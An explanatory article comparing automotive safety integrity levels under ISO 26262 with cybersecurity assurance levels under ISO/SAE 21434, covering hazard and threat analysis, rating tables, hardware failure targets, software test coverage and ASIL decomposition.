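# Cybersecurity assurance levels and automotive safety integrity levels compared

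## Graded assurance in the two car standards

Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) and cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) are grades that engineers assign to a road vehicle's electronics to decide how carefully the electronics must be developed. ASILs come from ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety, and concern harm from malfunctioning electronics. CALs come from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard on vehicle cybersecurity, and concern harm from attacks on the electronics. ASILs run from A, the least stringent, to D, while CALs are numbered from 1 upwards.

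Engineers grade their effort because no manufacturer can afford to treat every part of a car as though lives depended on it. They could have outsiders review every design document for a reading lamp, test its software at every boundary value and pay specialists to try to break into it, but that would leave less time and money for the brakes. Developing the brakes with only the care that suits a reading lamp would be far worse. Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, a slide deck from the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, traces the CAL idea to 2016 and to an industry need for enough confidence without under- or over-engineering. He doesn't estimate the saving, but he lists the usual complaints that the independent security evaluations used for smartcards and smart meters are slow, expensive and hard to extend across the great variety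 of parts in a car.

### What each standard covers

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published ISO 26262 in 2011 and revised it in 2018. The standard adapts IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics in any industry. The first edition applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The marked-up comparison of the editions in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) shows that the second applies to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. ISO is now revising the standard again. On 14 October 2026 it opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as the division of work between customers and suppliers (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2026).

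Part 1 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), limits the standard to hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction can come from a systematic fault, such as a programming mistake in every copy of the software, or from a random hardware failure, such as a chip wearing out. The standard excludes fire, electric shock and toxic substances unless a malfunction directly causes them. It also excludes nominal performance, which is whether a system that works exactly as its designers intended is good enough.

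ISO and SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, published ISO/SAE 21434 in August 2021. It replaced SAE J3061, a guidebook that a timeline by the security firm NCC Group (2025) lists under January 2016. The new standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE, 2021), applies to the electronics of series-production vehicles, including spare parts, from first concept to decommissioning. Engineers may consider servers outside the vehicle, but the requirements do not cover them. The standard does not prescribe any particular technology.

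A malfunction is unintentional, whereas ISO/SAE defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions. In one of ISO's functional safety examples, a system compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault, and switches to a safe state. The check misses a double failure only if both sensors go wrong and still read within 5 °C of each other. With random wear, that would be unlikely unless a common cause affected both sensors, but an attacker who can write to both readings can choose two false values that agree.

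Engineers can also estimate how often a type of chip fails, but they have no comparable rate for how often someone will decide to attack. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore has them rate attack feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry out the attack. These ratings become outdated as attack techniques improve and researchers find new vulnerabilities in unchanged software, so the standard requires companies to keep monitoring and managing weaknesses until support for the product ends.

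### How a goal passes on its level

Work under either standard begins with an item, the vehicle system or combination of systems under analysis. ISO/SAE's example is braking, including all the electronics and software involved. Under ISO 26262, engineers derive safety goals from a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of the item. A safety goal is a top-level requirement, for example that the car must not brake hard without a command. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers derive cybersecurity goals from a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), for example that nobody outside the car can forge a braking command. The ASIL applies to the safety goal and the CAL to the cybersecurity goal.

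Goals are too general to build from, so engineers refine them into detailed requirements, and each requirement inherits the level of its parent. They then allocate the requirements to parts of the architecture, such as the electronic control units (small computers) spread around the vehicle. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) states that engineers develop each element to the highest CAL among the requirements it carries. ASILs generally work the same way. If a control unit carries nine requirements at low levels and one at the top level, engineers must develop the whole unit to the top level, which gives them a good reason to move the function with the top-level requirement to another unit.

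ISO 26262 also lets engineers lower an inherited level through ASIL decomposition. They replace one requirement with redundant ones, assign these to elements that are sufficiently independent of each other, and may then develop each element to a lower ASIL. Decomposition does not relax the requirements on random hardware failures, and the reviews, audits and assessments that confirm safety stay at the level of the original safety goal.

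Levels are often inherited across company boundaries. The supply chain Wooderson describes runs from the carmaker to a component supplier, then to software and hardware suppliers, and finally to a firm that licenses chip designs. A level lets the carmaker tell each of them how thoroughly to work without writing out every step. In cybersecurity, the customer and supplier also make an interface agreement over who does what, and each writes its own plan. Wooderson acknowledges that the same CAL cannot mean the same activities at every tier, since formal methods for verifying hardware, for instance, make no sense for a complete vehicle. He suggests a separate profile of activities for each tier.

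A chipmaker may design a microcontroller before it has a customer or a particular car in mind. It then assumes a set of requirements and a level, and develops the chip to those. ISO calls the result ASIL capability, the ability to meet assumed safety requirements at a given ASIL. The buyer still has to check that the assumptions hold in the actual item.

### Risk, strength and rigour

Wooderson defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", a definition he takes from the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 15026-1, a vocabulary standard for systems and software. The final draft of its successor, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance* (2025), builds on the same idea and centres on claims supported by argument and evidence. Assurance in this sense depends on what the people who rely on a product have good grounds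 to believe, so even an excellent lock provides none if they have no such grounds for believing it is excellent.

The word "level" can be confusing because it could measure at least three things. The first is the size of a risk, which combines how bad an event would be with how easily it could happen. The second is the strength of a protection, or how much it would withstand. The third is process rigour, the breadth and depth with which engineers carry out activities such as review and testing. Breadth is how many kinds of check they use, such as interface tests, penetration tests and fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks), and depth is how thoroughly they apply each one.

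The strength of a security measure, the care taken in building and testing it, and the risk to the car can vary separately. A programmer can implement a strong cipher carelessly, and a team can test a weak password check thoroughly enough to be confident that it is weak. When someone publishes a new hacking tool, the risk to cars already on the road rises immediately, although the care that went into building them hasn't changed.

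A CAL is meant to express rigour alone. Lightman (2025), co-chair of the project group revising the scheme, explains in *Overview of PAS 8475* that a CAL should rest on stable factors and not directly on risk, because engineers assign it early, in the concept phase, and risk can change over time. The example scheme in ISO/SAE 21434 therefore derives the CAL from impact and attack vector, the kind of access an attack needs. The standard's risk value, a number from 1 to 5, comes from impact and attack feasibility. Because both depend on impact, they will often rise together, and a reader can easily mistake a CAL for a risk score.

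The project group has proposed a separate measure of strength, targeted attack feasibility (TAF), which is the attack feasibility that should remain once security controls are in place. In Lightman's example, a customer is developing an item in which a secure gateway protects a component bought from a supplier. The customer gives the supplier a rating of TAF 1 for the component's communication pathway, which means that the supplier's measures must reduce the feasibility of a given attack path to medium. The supplier learns how strong the protection must be, can choose how to provide it, and does not see the item's architecture. The rating does not specify how much testing the supplier must do.

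The inputs to an ASIL (severity, exposure and controllability) describe a risk, but ISO defines the ASIL by the ISO 26262 requirements that apply and the safety measures needed to avoid an unreasonable risk. Some of those requirements concern how the work is done, and others concern the product, including numerical targets for random hardware failures. A single ASIL therefore reflects the size of a risk and sets both the required strength and the required rigour, whereas cybersecurity engineers use three separate scales for these purposes.

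| What a level might express | ISO 26262 | ISO/SAE 21434 and its proposed supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | Severity, exposure and controllability, which together give the ASIL | Risk value, from impact and attack feasibility |
| Strength of the protection | Safety measures and hardware failure targets that depend on the ASIL | TAF, a proposal outside the 2021 standard |
| Rigour of the work | Methods and reviews that depend on the ASIL | CAL, from impact and attack vector in the example scheme |

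### Binding text, guidance and law

The two levels also differ in authority. Standards contain normative text, which anyone claiming conformity must follow, and informative text, which explains or illustrates and is not binding. Normative provisions also vary in force, and ISO/SAE 21434 labels each of its own as a requirement, a recommendation or a permission.

ASILs are normative, so an engineer who claims conformity cannot skip the grading. In Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the classification of hazardous events and the determination of safety goals are in the clause on requirements and recommendations, and another clause covers provisions that depend on the ASIL. The longer explanation of how to carry out a HARA is in an informative annex, so some of the guidance on choosing a rating is only advice.

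The CAL scheme is entirely in Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434, which is informative. Wooderson stresses that conformance with the standard is mandatory whatever the CAL, and that the level only justifies how broadly and deeply engineers carry out each activity. A company that adopts the scheme therefore cannot use a low CAL to avoid a requirement. An ASIL, by contrast, helps decide which requirements apply.

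ISO/SAE 21434 has some binding rules that allow lighter treatment, but they do not use CALs. For a threat scenario with the lowest risk value, 1, engineers may omit the clauses on the cybersecurity concept, product development and validation. They must still treat any remaining risk, and can argue that ordinary quality management plus some additional measures is enough. ISO 26262 has a similar minimum level, QM ("quality management"), for hazardous events that need no ASIL. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers may also adapt or omit other cybersecurity activities if they give a rationale and have it reviewed.

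This gap in authority may narrow. According to Lightman, the supplement on CAL and TAF will contain requirements on how to determine and use CALs, while TAF will remain informative. ISO/SAE had published a draft of the supplement, *Road vehicles* (2026), by July 2026.

Both standards are voluntary, so they bind only those who claim conformity. Legal pressure comes mainly from UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, which the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted in June 2020. To obtain type approval, the official permission to put a vehicle model on the market, a manufacturer must hold a certificate that its cybersecurity management system meets the regulation. This system consists of the processes by which the manufacturer handles cyber risk across the company and its suppliers. The manufacturer must also show the approval authority that it has assessed the risks to that vehicle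 type, protected the vehicle in proportion to them and tested the protection.

Companies can use ISO/SAE 21434 to build such a management system, and ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering* takes the elements of the system from the processes in that standard. The regulation does not require CALs, so a manufacturer can conform to ISO/SAE 21434, pass the audit and get its vehicle approved without assigning one.

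## How an ASIL is set and what it requires

Engineers use a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to derive safety goals, each with its own ASIL, from a list of possible malfunctions. They carry it out once they know what the item should do, but before they choose the hardware or write the software. They first define the item's functions, its boundary and the other systems it exchanges signals with. Then they analyse it as though it had no internal safety mechanisms, a rule that *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) takes from Part 3 of ISO 26262. For example, the HARA ignores a brake controller's planned self-test, even if the test will catch most faults. Otherwise a team could cite the self-test to justify a lower ASIL, then use the lower ASIL to justify building the self-test with less care.

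### From a malfunction to a safety goal

Under ISO 26262, engineers can choose how they look for malfunctions. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) applied the process to a lane-centring system, and the steering and brakes it depends on, for the US road safety regulator. They considered seven ways each function could go wrong: it could be missing, too strong, too weak, intermittent, wrongly directed, uncommanded or stuck. If the function is to slow the car when the driver presses the pedal, for example, "missing" means the car won't brake and "uncommanded" means it brakes by itself. They also used a second method to find commands that become unsafe in particular circumstances, and combined the results into one list of hazards.

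A hazard missing from this list never gets a rating. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, points out that several of the techniques named in ISO 26262, such as brainstorming, checklists and quality history, depend on what the participants have experienced and can remember. She expects these techniques to miss hazards in new technology. She also notes that two systems can interact dangerously even when both work as their designers intended, and the standard's definition of a hazard may not cover such a case.

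A malfunction does harm only in certain situations, so engineers next pair each malfunction with the driving situations in which it might happen. Each pair is called a hazardous event. Unrequested hard braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind is one hazardous event, and the same braking at walking pace in a car park is another. Brewer and colleagues considered 14 driving situations for steering without a mechanical linkage, 26 for electric power steering, 48 for lane centring and 201 for conventional hydraulic brakes.

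The engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, and look up the resulting ASIL in a table. Brewer and colleagues then assign the hazard as a whole the highest ASIL found in any situation. For example, if unrequested braking is rated D on the motorway and QM (no ASIL needed) in the car park, the hazard gets a D.

The last step is to write the safety goals. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), engineers write one for every hazardous event not rated QM. For the braking example, it could be "the car must not brake hard without a command". A goal that covers several events takes the highest ASIL among them. Each goal states what must not happen but not how to prevent it, so the engineers can still choose between a second sensor, a separate monitoring chip and a limit on braking force.

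Engineers can arrive at too low an ASIL by dividing driving situations too finely. Driving on a wet road might take up 12 per cent of a car's operating time, which puts it in the highest exposure class. If a team divides wet-road driving into twelve situations by type of road, traffic and time of day, each takes up about 1 per cent and falls into a lower class, although the car spends just as long on wet roads. Part 3 therefore requires engineers to make sure that the level of detail does not lower the ASIL inappropriately.

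### The three ratings

Severity describes how badly the event would hurt people, including pedestrians and the occupants of other vehicles. Exposure describes how common the driving situation is. Controllability describes how well the people involved could avoid the harm. Higher controllability numbers mean less control, so C3 covers events that people can hardly control. The table gives the classes with the bands suggested in the standard. AIS is the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which doctors grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (the most severe).

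| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries: AIS 0, with less than a 10% chance of AIS 1–6 | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries: more than a 10% chance of AIS 1–6 | Very low: less than once a year for the great majority of drivers | Simply controllable: at least 99% of people avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable: more than a 10% chance of AIS 3–6 | Low: a few times a year for the great majority of drivers, or under 1% of operating time | Normally controllable: 90% to 99% avoid the harm |
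| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries: more than a 10% chance of AIS 5–6 | Medium: once a month or more for an average driver, or 1% to 10% of operating time | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: fewer than 90% avoid the harm |
| 4 | (no such class) | High: almost every drive, or more than 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

The class names are binding, but the bands are only advice. Where a rating is in doubt, engineers must choose the more conservative class.

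An event can be rated S3 even if it is unlikely to kill anyone. A crash that would cause a critical injury slightly more than one time in ten, and leave people unhurt the rest of the time, belongs in S3. S3 is also the highest severity class, so a crash that kills one person gets the same rating as one that kills thirty people in a coach.

The consultancy Kugler Maag stresses that the exposure rating concerns only how likely a driver is to be in a situation where the fault could have an effect. People often misread it as the chance that the part will fail. A brake controller that fails weekly has the same exposure rating for motorway driving as one that never fails.

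Engineers can measure exposure by how long a situation lasts or by how often it comes up, and the two measures can give very different ratings. Starting the car happens on every drive, which makes it E4 by frequency, but it takes up far less than 1 per cent of operating time, which makes it E2 by duration. Duration suits a fault that does harm only if it arises during the situation, while frequency suits one that is already present and takes effect when the situation begins. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, complains that a team can change the score completely by switching from one measure to the other. He also asks where the border lies between "a few times a year" and "once a month or more".

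Engineers can get some help from published examples. The VDA, the German car industry association, has compiled a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes based on statistical data. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) describes a method and gives example results for collisions caused by motion control systems.

Controllability is the hardest of the three to support with data. It is the estimated probability that the driver, or someone else at risk, can gain enough control to avoid the harm. ISO assumes average drivers in a fit state, though sometimes it is a pedestrian who must react, by jumping out of the way. Van Eikema Hommes notes that testing a statistically valid sample of drivers takes a great deal of time and money, and that the tests should use the actual warnings and controls, which usually do not exist when engineers set the ASIL.

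She suggests that without statistically valid probabilities, the cautious course is to rely on severity alone. In ISO's scheme, this would mean setting exposure and controllability to their worst classes. Every S1 event would then get ASIL B, every S2 event ASIL C and every S3 event ASIL D, and no event would get ASIL A. This would be simple and hard to manipulate, but engineers would lose most of the distinctions they wanted a grading scheme to make.

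A car that drives itself may have no steering wheel or pedals. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance on controllability for such vehicles, so they used C3 throughout. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that engineers record, alongside the C class, evidence from fault-injection tests and studies of human observers, so that a reviewer can trace the class to data.

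### The determination table and the sum rule

The three ratings determine the ASIL according to a table in Part 3. Brewer and colleagues reproduce this table, which covers the 36 combinations in which no rating is zero.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
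| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives a shortcut that reproduces the whole ASIL table by adding the digits of the three ratings. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. If any rating is zero, the event gets no ASIL, whatever the other two are.

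In the braking example, engineers might rate the motorway event S3, E4 and C3, because a lorry could crush the car, people drive on motorways often, and neither driver has time to react. The total is 10, which gives ASIL D. They might rate the car park event S1, E4 and C1. That total is 6, which gives QM.

Half of the 36 combinations give QM. Eight give A, six give B, three give C, and one gives D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists typical ratings of ASIL D for inadvertent airbag deployment and self-steering, ASIL B for failed brake lights, and ASIL A for failure of the rear lights on both sides.

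Under the sum rule, lowering any of the three ratings by one step takes one off the total, so the ASIL usually falls by one level. The exceptions are an event already at QM, which stays there, and a rating that drops to zero, which removes the ASIL entirely. For instance, an event rated S3, E4 and C1 is ASIL B, but if the engineers change C1 to C0, it becomes QM rather than ASIL A.

Lowering an ASIL saves money. Krisper writes that moving from D to C halves the development effort, though he offers no data for the figure. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, write that cost constantly pushes the industry towards lower ASILs, and they count this pressure among the causes of inconsistent ratings.

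### Why the ASIL is not a product

Multiplying the severity, exposure and controllability class numbers does not determine the ASIL, although introductions to the subject often write it as "severity times exposure times controllability". S3, E4 and C1 multiply to 12, and so do S2, E2 and C3, but the table gives B for the first event and A for the second. A product of 8 can likewise mean A (S2, E4, C1) or QM (S2, E2, C2). Multiplication would also make a step from E2 to E1 count for more than a step from E4 to E3, since the first halves the product and the second reduces it by a quarter. In the table, both steps are worth one level.

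The formula does contain the sensible idea that probabilities multiply. Krisper describes the classes as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by some factor, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. In the suggested bands, the boundaries for exposure under the duration measure are 1 and 10 per cent of operating time, and those for controllability are the points where 1 and 10 per cent of people fail to avoid the harm. So one step in either rating corresponds to a factor of about ten.

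Suppose a situation fills 50 per cent of driving time and 5 per cent of drivers in it would fail to avoid a crash after a malfunction. If the malfunction occurs at a random moment, the chance that it leads to a crash is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 per cent. The chance is the same for a situation that fills 5 per cent of driving time but in which half of drivers would fail. The first situation is rated E4 and C2, and the second E3 and C3. The digits add up to 6 in both cases, so the ASIL is the same if the severity is equal.

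Severity fits this arithmetic less well, because nobody has established that an S3 injury is ten times as bad as an S2 injury. Krisper goes further, arguing that ranks can only be put in order, so adding them is as meaningless as multiplying them. He would replace the method with estimated probabilities. The sum rule still works as a way to remember the table, but it cannot show that the table is right. Two events with the same total have the same ASIL because the committee decided so, and their real risks may differ severalfold even within a single pair of bands.

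Another reason not to read the ASIL as a quantity of risk is that none of its three ratings covers how often the malfunction occurs, which a full calculation would include. The ratings describe only how bad things would be if the part failed. *Risk Management Core* (2023) therefore finds that risk assessment is only implicit in ISO 26262, where it is merged with the integrity that engineers must then achieve.

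### Hardware targets

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. The usual unit is the FIT ("failures in time"), equal to one failure per billion hours of operation. Part 5, on hardware, has two metrics for the circuit design and one for the overall failure rate.

The single-point fault metric concerns faults that violate a safety goal on their own. Engineers add up the failure rates of all the safety-related hardware and work out what share is harmless by itself or caught by a safety mechanism:

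single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of faults that violate the goal directly ÷ total failure rate)

At 99 per cent, no more than one failure in a hundred may get through.

The latent fault metric concerns faults that do no harm until a second one occurs. For example, a backup sensor could fail without anyone noticing, and the car would drive normally until the main sensor failed too. The metric excludes faults that violate the safety goal directly and gives the share of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults that do not stay hidden in this way. The third number, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures, is the average rate at which these failures violate the safety goal over the life of the car.

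Rajaram and Belz (2021), in an article for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, list the targets but not how binding they are. ISO puts an ASIL in brackets where a provision is only a recommendation at that level. The table combines the listed targets with this information from ISO.

| Metric | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | none | 90%, recommended | 97%, required | 99%, required |
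| Latent fault metric | none | 60%, recommended | 80%, recommended | 90%, required |
| Rate of goal violations | none | below 100 FIT, recommended | below 100 FIT, required | below 10 FIT, required |

ASIL A has no numerical targets. ASIL B has them, but a company can depart from all of them. ASILs B and C have the same target failure rate but differ in their design metrics and in how binding their targets are.

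Hardware can meet the percentage target and still exceed the permitted rate of violations, or the reverse. Suppose the hardware behind an ASIL D goal has a total failure rate of 2,000 FIT and just meets the 99 per cent target. The remaining 1 per cent is 20 FIT, which is twice the permitted rate. The engineers would have to use fewer or better components, or catch more of the faults. A very reliable circuit with no safety mechanisms could have a total rate of 8 FIT, which is within the limit, but a single-point fault metric of zero.

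Engineers can treat the failure rate as a budget. In Schildbach's example, the supplier of a control unit specifies 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT for the sensors, wiring and other parts that serve the same ASIL D goal.

However, they do not have to calculate an overall rate. Infineon, another chipmaker, explains that Part 5 offers two alternative methods for showing that the remaining risk is low enough. One is the probabilistic metric. In the other, which ISO (2018) calls evaluation of each cause of safety goal violation, engineers examine the possible faults individually.

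A target of 10 FIT is strict for a single car but less so for a fleet. If a million cars each run for 300 hours a year, they total 300 million hours, so 10 FIT would allow three violations of the safety goal every year and 100 FIT would allow thirty. Schildbach regards these rates as too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles, but he adds that they are development targets and that finished systems perform far better.

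A component's good record on the road can sometimes replace the development process. For this "proven in use" argument, Schildbach gives a limit of 1 FIT (one failure per billion hours of operation) at ASIL D, rising tenfold with each lower level to 1,000 FIT at ASIL A. A fleet of a million cars would need more than three years to accumulate one billion hours, so the argument is of little use for a new ASIL D component.

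### Software methods

Software faults are systematic, so there is no comparable failure rate to limit, and ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development instead. According to Salay and Czarnecki (2018) in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Part 6 rests on the principle that developing software with adequate rigour can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The standard does not require engineers to confirm this by measuring the error rate.

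Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in Part 6, in 16 groups. Some, such as coding guidelines, are meant to prevent faults. Others help engineers find and repair faults through verification and testing, and a few help the software cope with faults that remain. Each method has one of three marks in a table for each ASIL: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended, and "o" for no recommendation for or against. A team that leaves out a recommended method must explain how it still meets the underlying requirement.

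Code coverage shows clearly how the recommendations tighten. It measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues (2015), in *Assisted Coverage Closure*, set out the marks from the first edition:

| What the tests must exercise | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every function at least once | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Every statement at least once | ++ | ++ | + | + |
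| Every outcome of every branch | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently (MC/DC) | + | + | + | ++ |

Suppose a program should sound a chime if the car is moving and a door is open. One test, with the car moving and the door open, executes every statement. Branch coverage needs a second test in which the chime stays silent, and the tester might choose a stationary car with its doors shut. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", both tests still pass. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tester to vary each condition while holding the other steady, so one test must have a moving car with its doors shut. In that test the chime sounds when it shouldn't, so the tester finds the mistake.

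The mark for statement coverage weakens at C and D, where the stricter criteria make it redundant. Tests that exercise every outcome of every branch normally execute every statement as well.

Other methods follow a similar pattern, though some are recommended equally strongly at every level. In the table for software unit testing that Khastgir and colleagues reproduce, testing against requirements and testing interfaces are highly recommended at every level. Injecting faults is recommended from A to C and highly recommended at D. Comparing the code's behaviour with that of the model it was written from becomes highly recommended at C, and Khastgir and colleagues note that this adds considerably to the cost.

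Nellis and colleagues point out that a program can reach full branch coverage and still not do what its programmers intended. They value coverage mainly for revealing untested code, which may mean that someone forgot a requirement, wrote an unwanted feature, worked from a vague specification or left in code that can never run. A person has to judge which of these explanations applies, and Nellis and colleagues warn against using automatically generated inputs merely to raise coverage to 100 per cent.

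The tables are also designed for software that people can specify and read. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods would still apply to machine learning, weighting each by how strongly ISO recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each remained usable. If there was a specification but nobody could interpret the program, nearly all the testing methods remained usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods did. They proposed new kinds of specification for such components because training examples cannot cover every case the software will encounter.

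### Who checks the work

A higher ASIL also requires checkers to be more independent. Under Part 2 of ISO 26262, on safety management, a functional safety assessor judges whether the item has achieved functional safety. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department that developed the item in management, resources and release authority. At ASIL C, the assessor must come from outside the development team and report to a different direct superior. At ASIL B, the standard only recommends an assessment, but if the company carries one out, the assessor must be someone who did not create the work. The standard has no such provision for ASIL A.

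Even at ASIL D, the assessor can be an employee of the same carmaker. The independence rule is meant to ensure that nobody whose deadline depends on a favourable assessment has power over the assessor.

Reviewers of the HARA must have the degree of independence required for ASIL D, whatever level the HARA assigns. If the required independence depended on the result, a team that wrongly rated a dangerous event as QM would avoid the review most likely to catch the error.

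### Splitting a level between two parts

Developing a complicated component to ASIL D can be so expensive that engineers prefer to use two simpler or less demanding ones instead. ASIL decomposition allows this if each component can satisfy the original requirement on its own. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) notes that engineers can apply decomposition at any stage of refinement, from functional requirements down to individual hardware or software requirements, and advises doing so as early as possible.

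For a requirement at ASIL D, Part 9 of the standard permits three splits:

- one part at C and the other at A
- both parts at B
- one part at D and the other at QM

Engineers write the original level in brackets, so a part developed to B under the second option is labelled "B(D)". The brackets show that the safety goal is still at D.

A sum rule works here too. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, each permitted split of D adds up to 4. A requirement at ASIL C can also be split into B and A, or C and QM. The intuition is the same as for the determination table. If two parts fail independently, the chance of both failing at once is the product of their separate chances. For software this is only an analogy, since neither part has a known failure rate.

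In the braking example, a main controller could calculate the braking force while a separate monitor cuts off the actuator whenever the car brakes without a command. Either one prevents the hazard if it works properly. The engineers might develop both to ASIL B, or they might develop a long, frequently updated control program at QM and a short monitoring program at ASIL D, which concentrates the expensive work on a few hundred lines of code.

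All of this depends on the two parts being sufficiently independent, which engineers must show by analysing dependent failures. These failures can have a common cause, such as a shared power supply, a shared clock, overheating of both chips or the same mistake in both designs, or they can cascade, when a fault in one part spreads to the other. Even a few common-cause failures make it much more likely that both parts fail together. If each part fails on one occasion in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million occasions. If 1 per cent of the failures have a common cause, both fail together about once in a hundred thousand occasions, roughly ten times as often.

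Duplicating the same software does not protect against programming mistakes, because both copies contain them. Krisper therefore lists diversity as a condition alongside independence and redundancy, and warns that decomposition raises costs tremendously. But Schildbach cites experiments in which separate teams writing versions of the same program were likely to make the same errors, and he concludes that redundancy cannot protect software as reliably as it protects hardware. An attacker can also set out to defeat both parts at once.

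When two parts share a control unit, the highest ASIL on the unit applies to both unless the engineers can show freedom from interference. According to Schildbach, this requires hardware that stops one program from writing to another's memory, a watchdog that preserves the order and timing of each program's execution, and protection for messages passing between units. Without these, a fault in the QM control program could overwrite the memory of the ASIL D monitor, and the car would lose both at once.

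## How ISO/SAE 21434 rates impact, attack feasibility and risk

Engineers carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to work out how someone could attack a vehicle system, how much harm each attack would do and how easily it could succeed. They do this at least once in the concept phase. They give each threat a risk value from 1 to 5 and decide what to do about it. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) points out that ISO/SAE 21434 states what engineers must do but lets them choose how. The standard fixes the names of the levels, but its scoring tables are mostly examples in informative annexes, and a company may use its own instead.

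### From assets to threat scenarios

A TARA starts from an item definition like the one for a HARA. Engineers add a preliminary architecture and their security assumptions, for example that certain messages are encrypted. They then list the assets, which ISO/SAE define as objects that have value or contribute to value. An asset can be a control unit, a program, a secret key or the messages between two units. Each asset has at least one property worth protecting, usually confidentiality (outsiders can't read it), integrity (outsiders can't change it) or availability (it works when someone needs it).

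For each asset, the engineers write a damage scenario, which describes what would happen to road users if the asset lost one of these properties. In an example from Abouelnaga and Jakobs, the asset is the data communication for the brakes. The damage scenario for a loss of integrity is that the car brakes fully at high speed without a command to do so and collides with another vehicle.

A threat scenario is the possible cause of that damage. Here, an attacker sends forged messages to the brake controller over the car's internal network. Engineers can find threat scenarios in group discussion or with a checklist such as Microsoft's STRIDE (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) combines STRIDE with a public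 catalogue of attack patterns. Forging a braking command is spoofing. If the attacker instead floods the network so that the driver's real command never arrives, the threat is denial of service, and it leads to a different damage scenario in which the car fails to brake.

A damage scenario must affect a road user, a term that includes passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, motorists and vehicle owners. In *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) had to change HEAVENS, an older risk assessment method, because it mainly took the manufacturer's point of view. They explain that different organisations should reach similar results if they all consider the same end user. A company can still add other stakeholders, such as a fleet owner or itself.

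The owner can also be the attacker. Breier and Hou (2026) note in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that an owner who defeats a speed limiter or disables a safety monitor endangers other people, even though such attacks may look out of scope.

### Four kinds of impact

Engineers rate the impact of each damage scenario on a four-level scale in each of four categories: safety (injuries), finances (the road user's losses), operation (what the vehicle can still do) and privacy (information about identifiable people). *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces the example criteria for safety and operation, and the table lists them with the matching severity classes from ISO 26262.

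| Impact rating | Safety | ISO 26262 severity | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | S3 | Loss or impairment of a core vehicle function |
| Major | Severe and life-threatening injuries | S2 | Loss or impairment of an important vehicle function |
| Moderate | Light or moderate injuries | S1 | Partial degradation of a vehicle function |
| Negligible | No injuries | S0 | No impairment, or none that anyone would notice |

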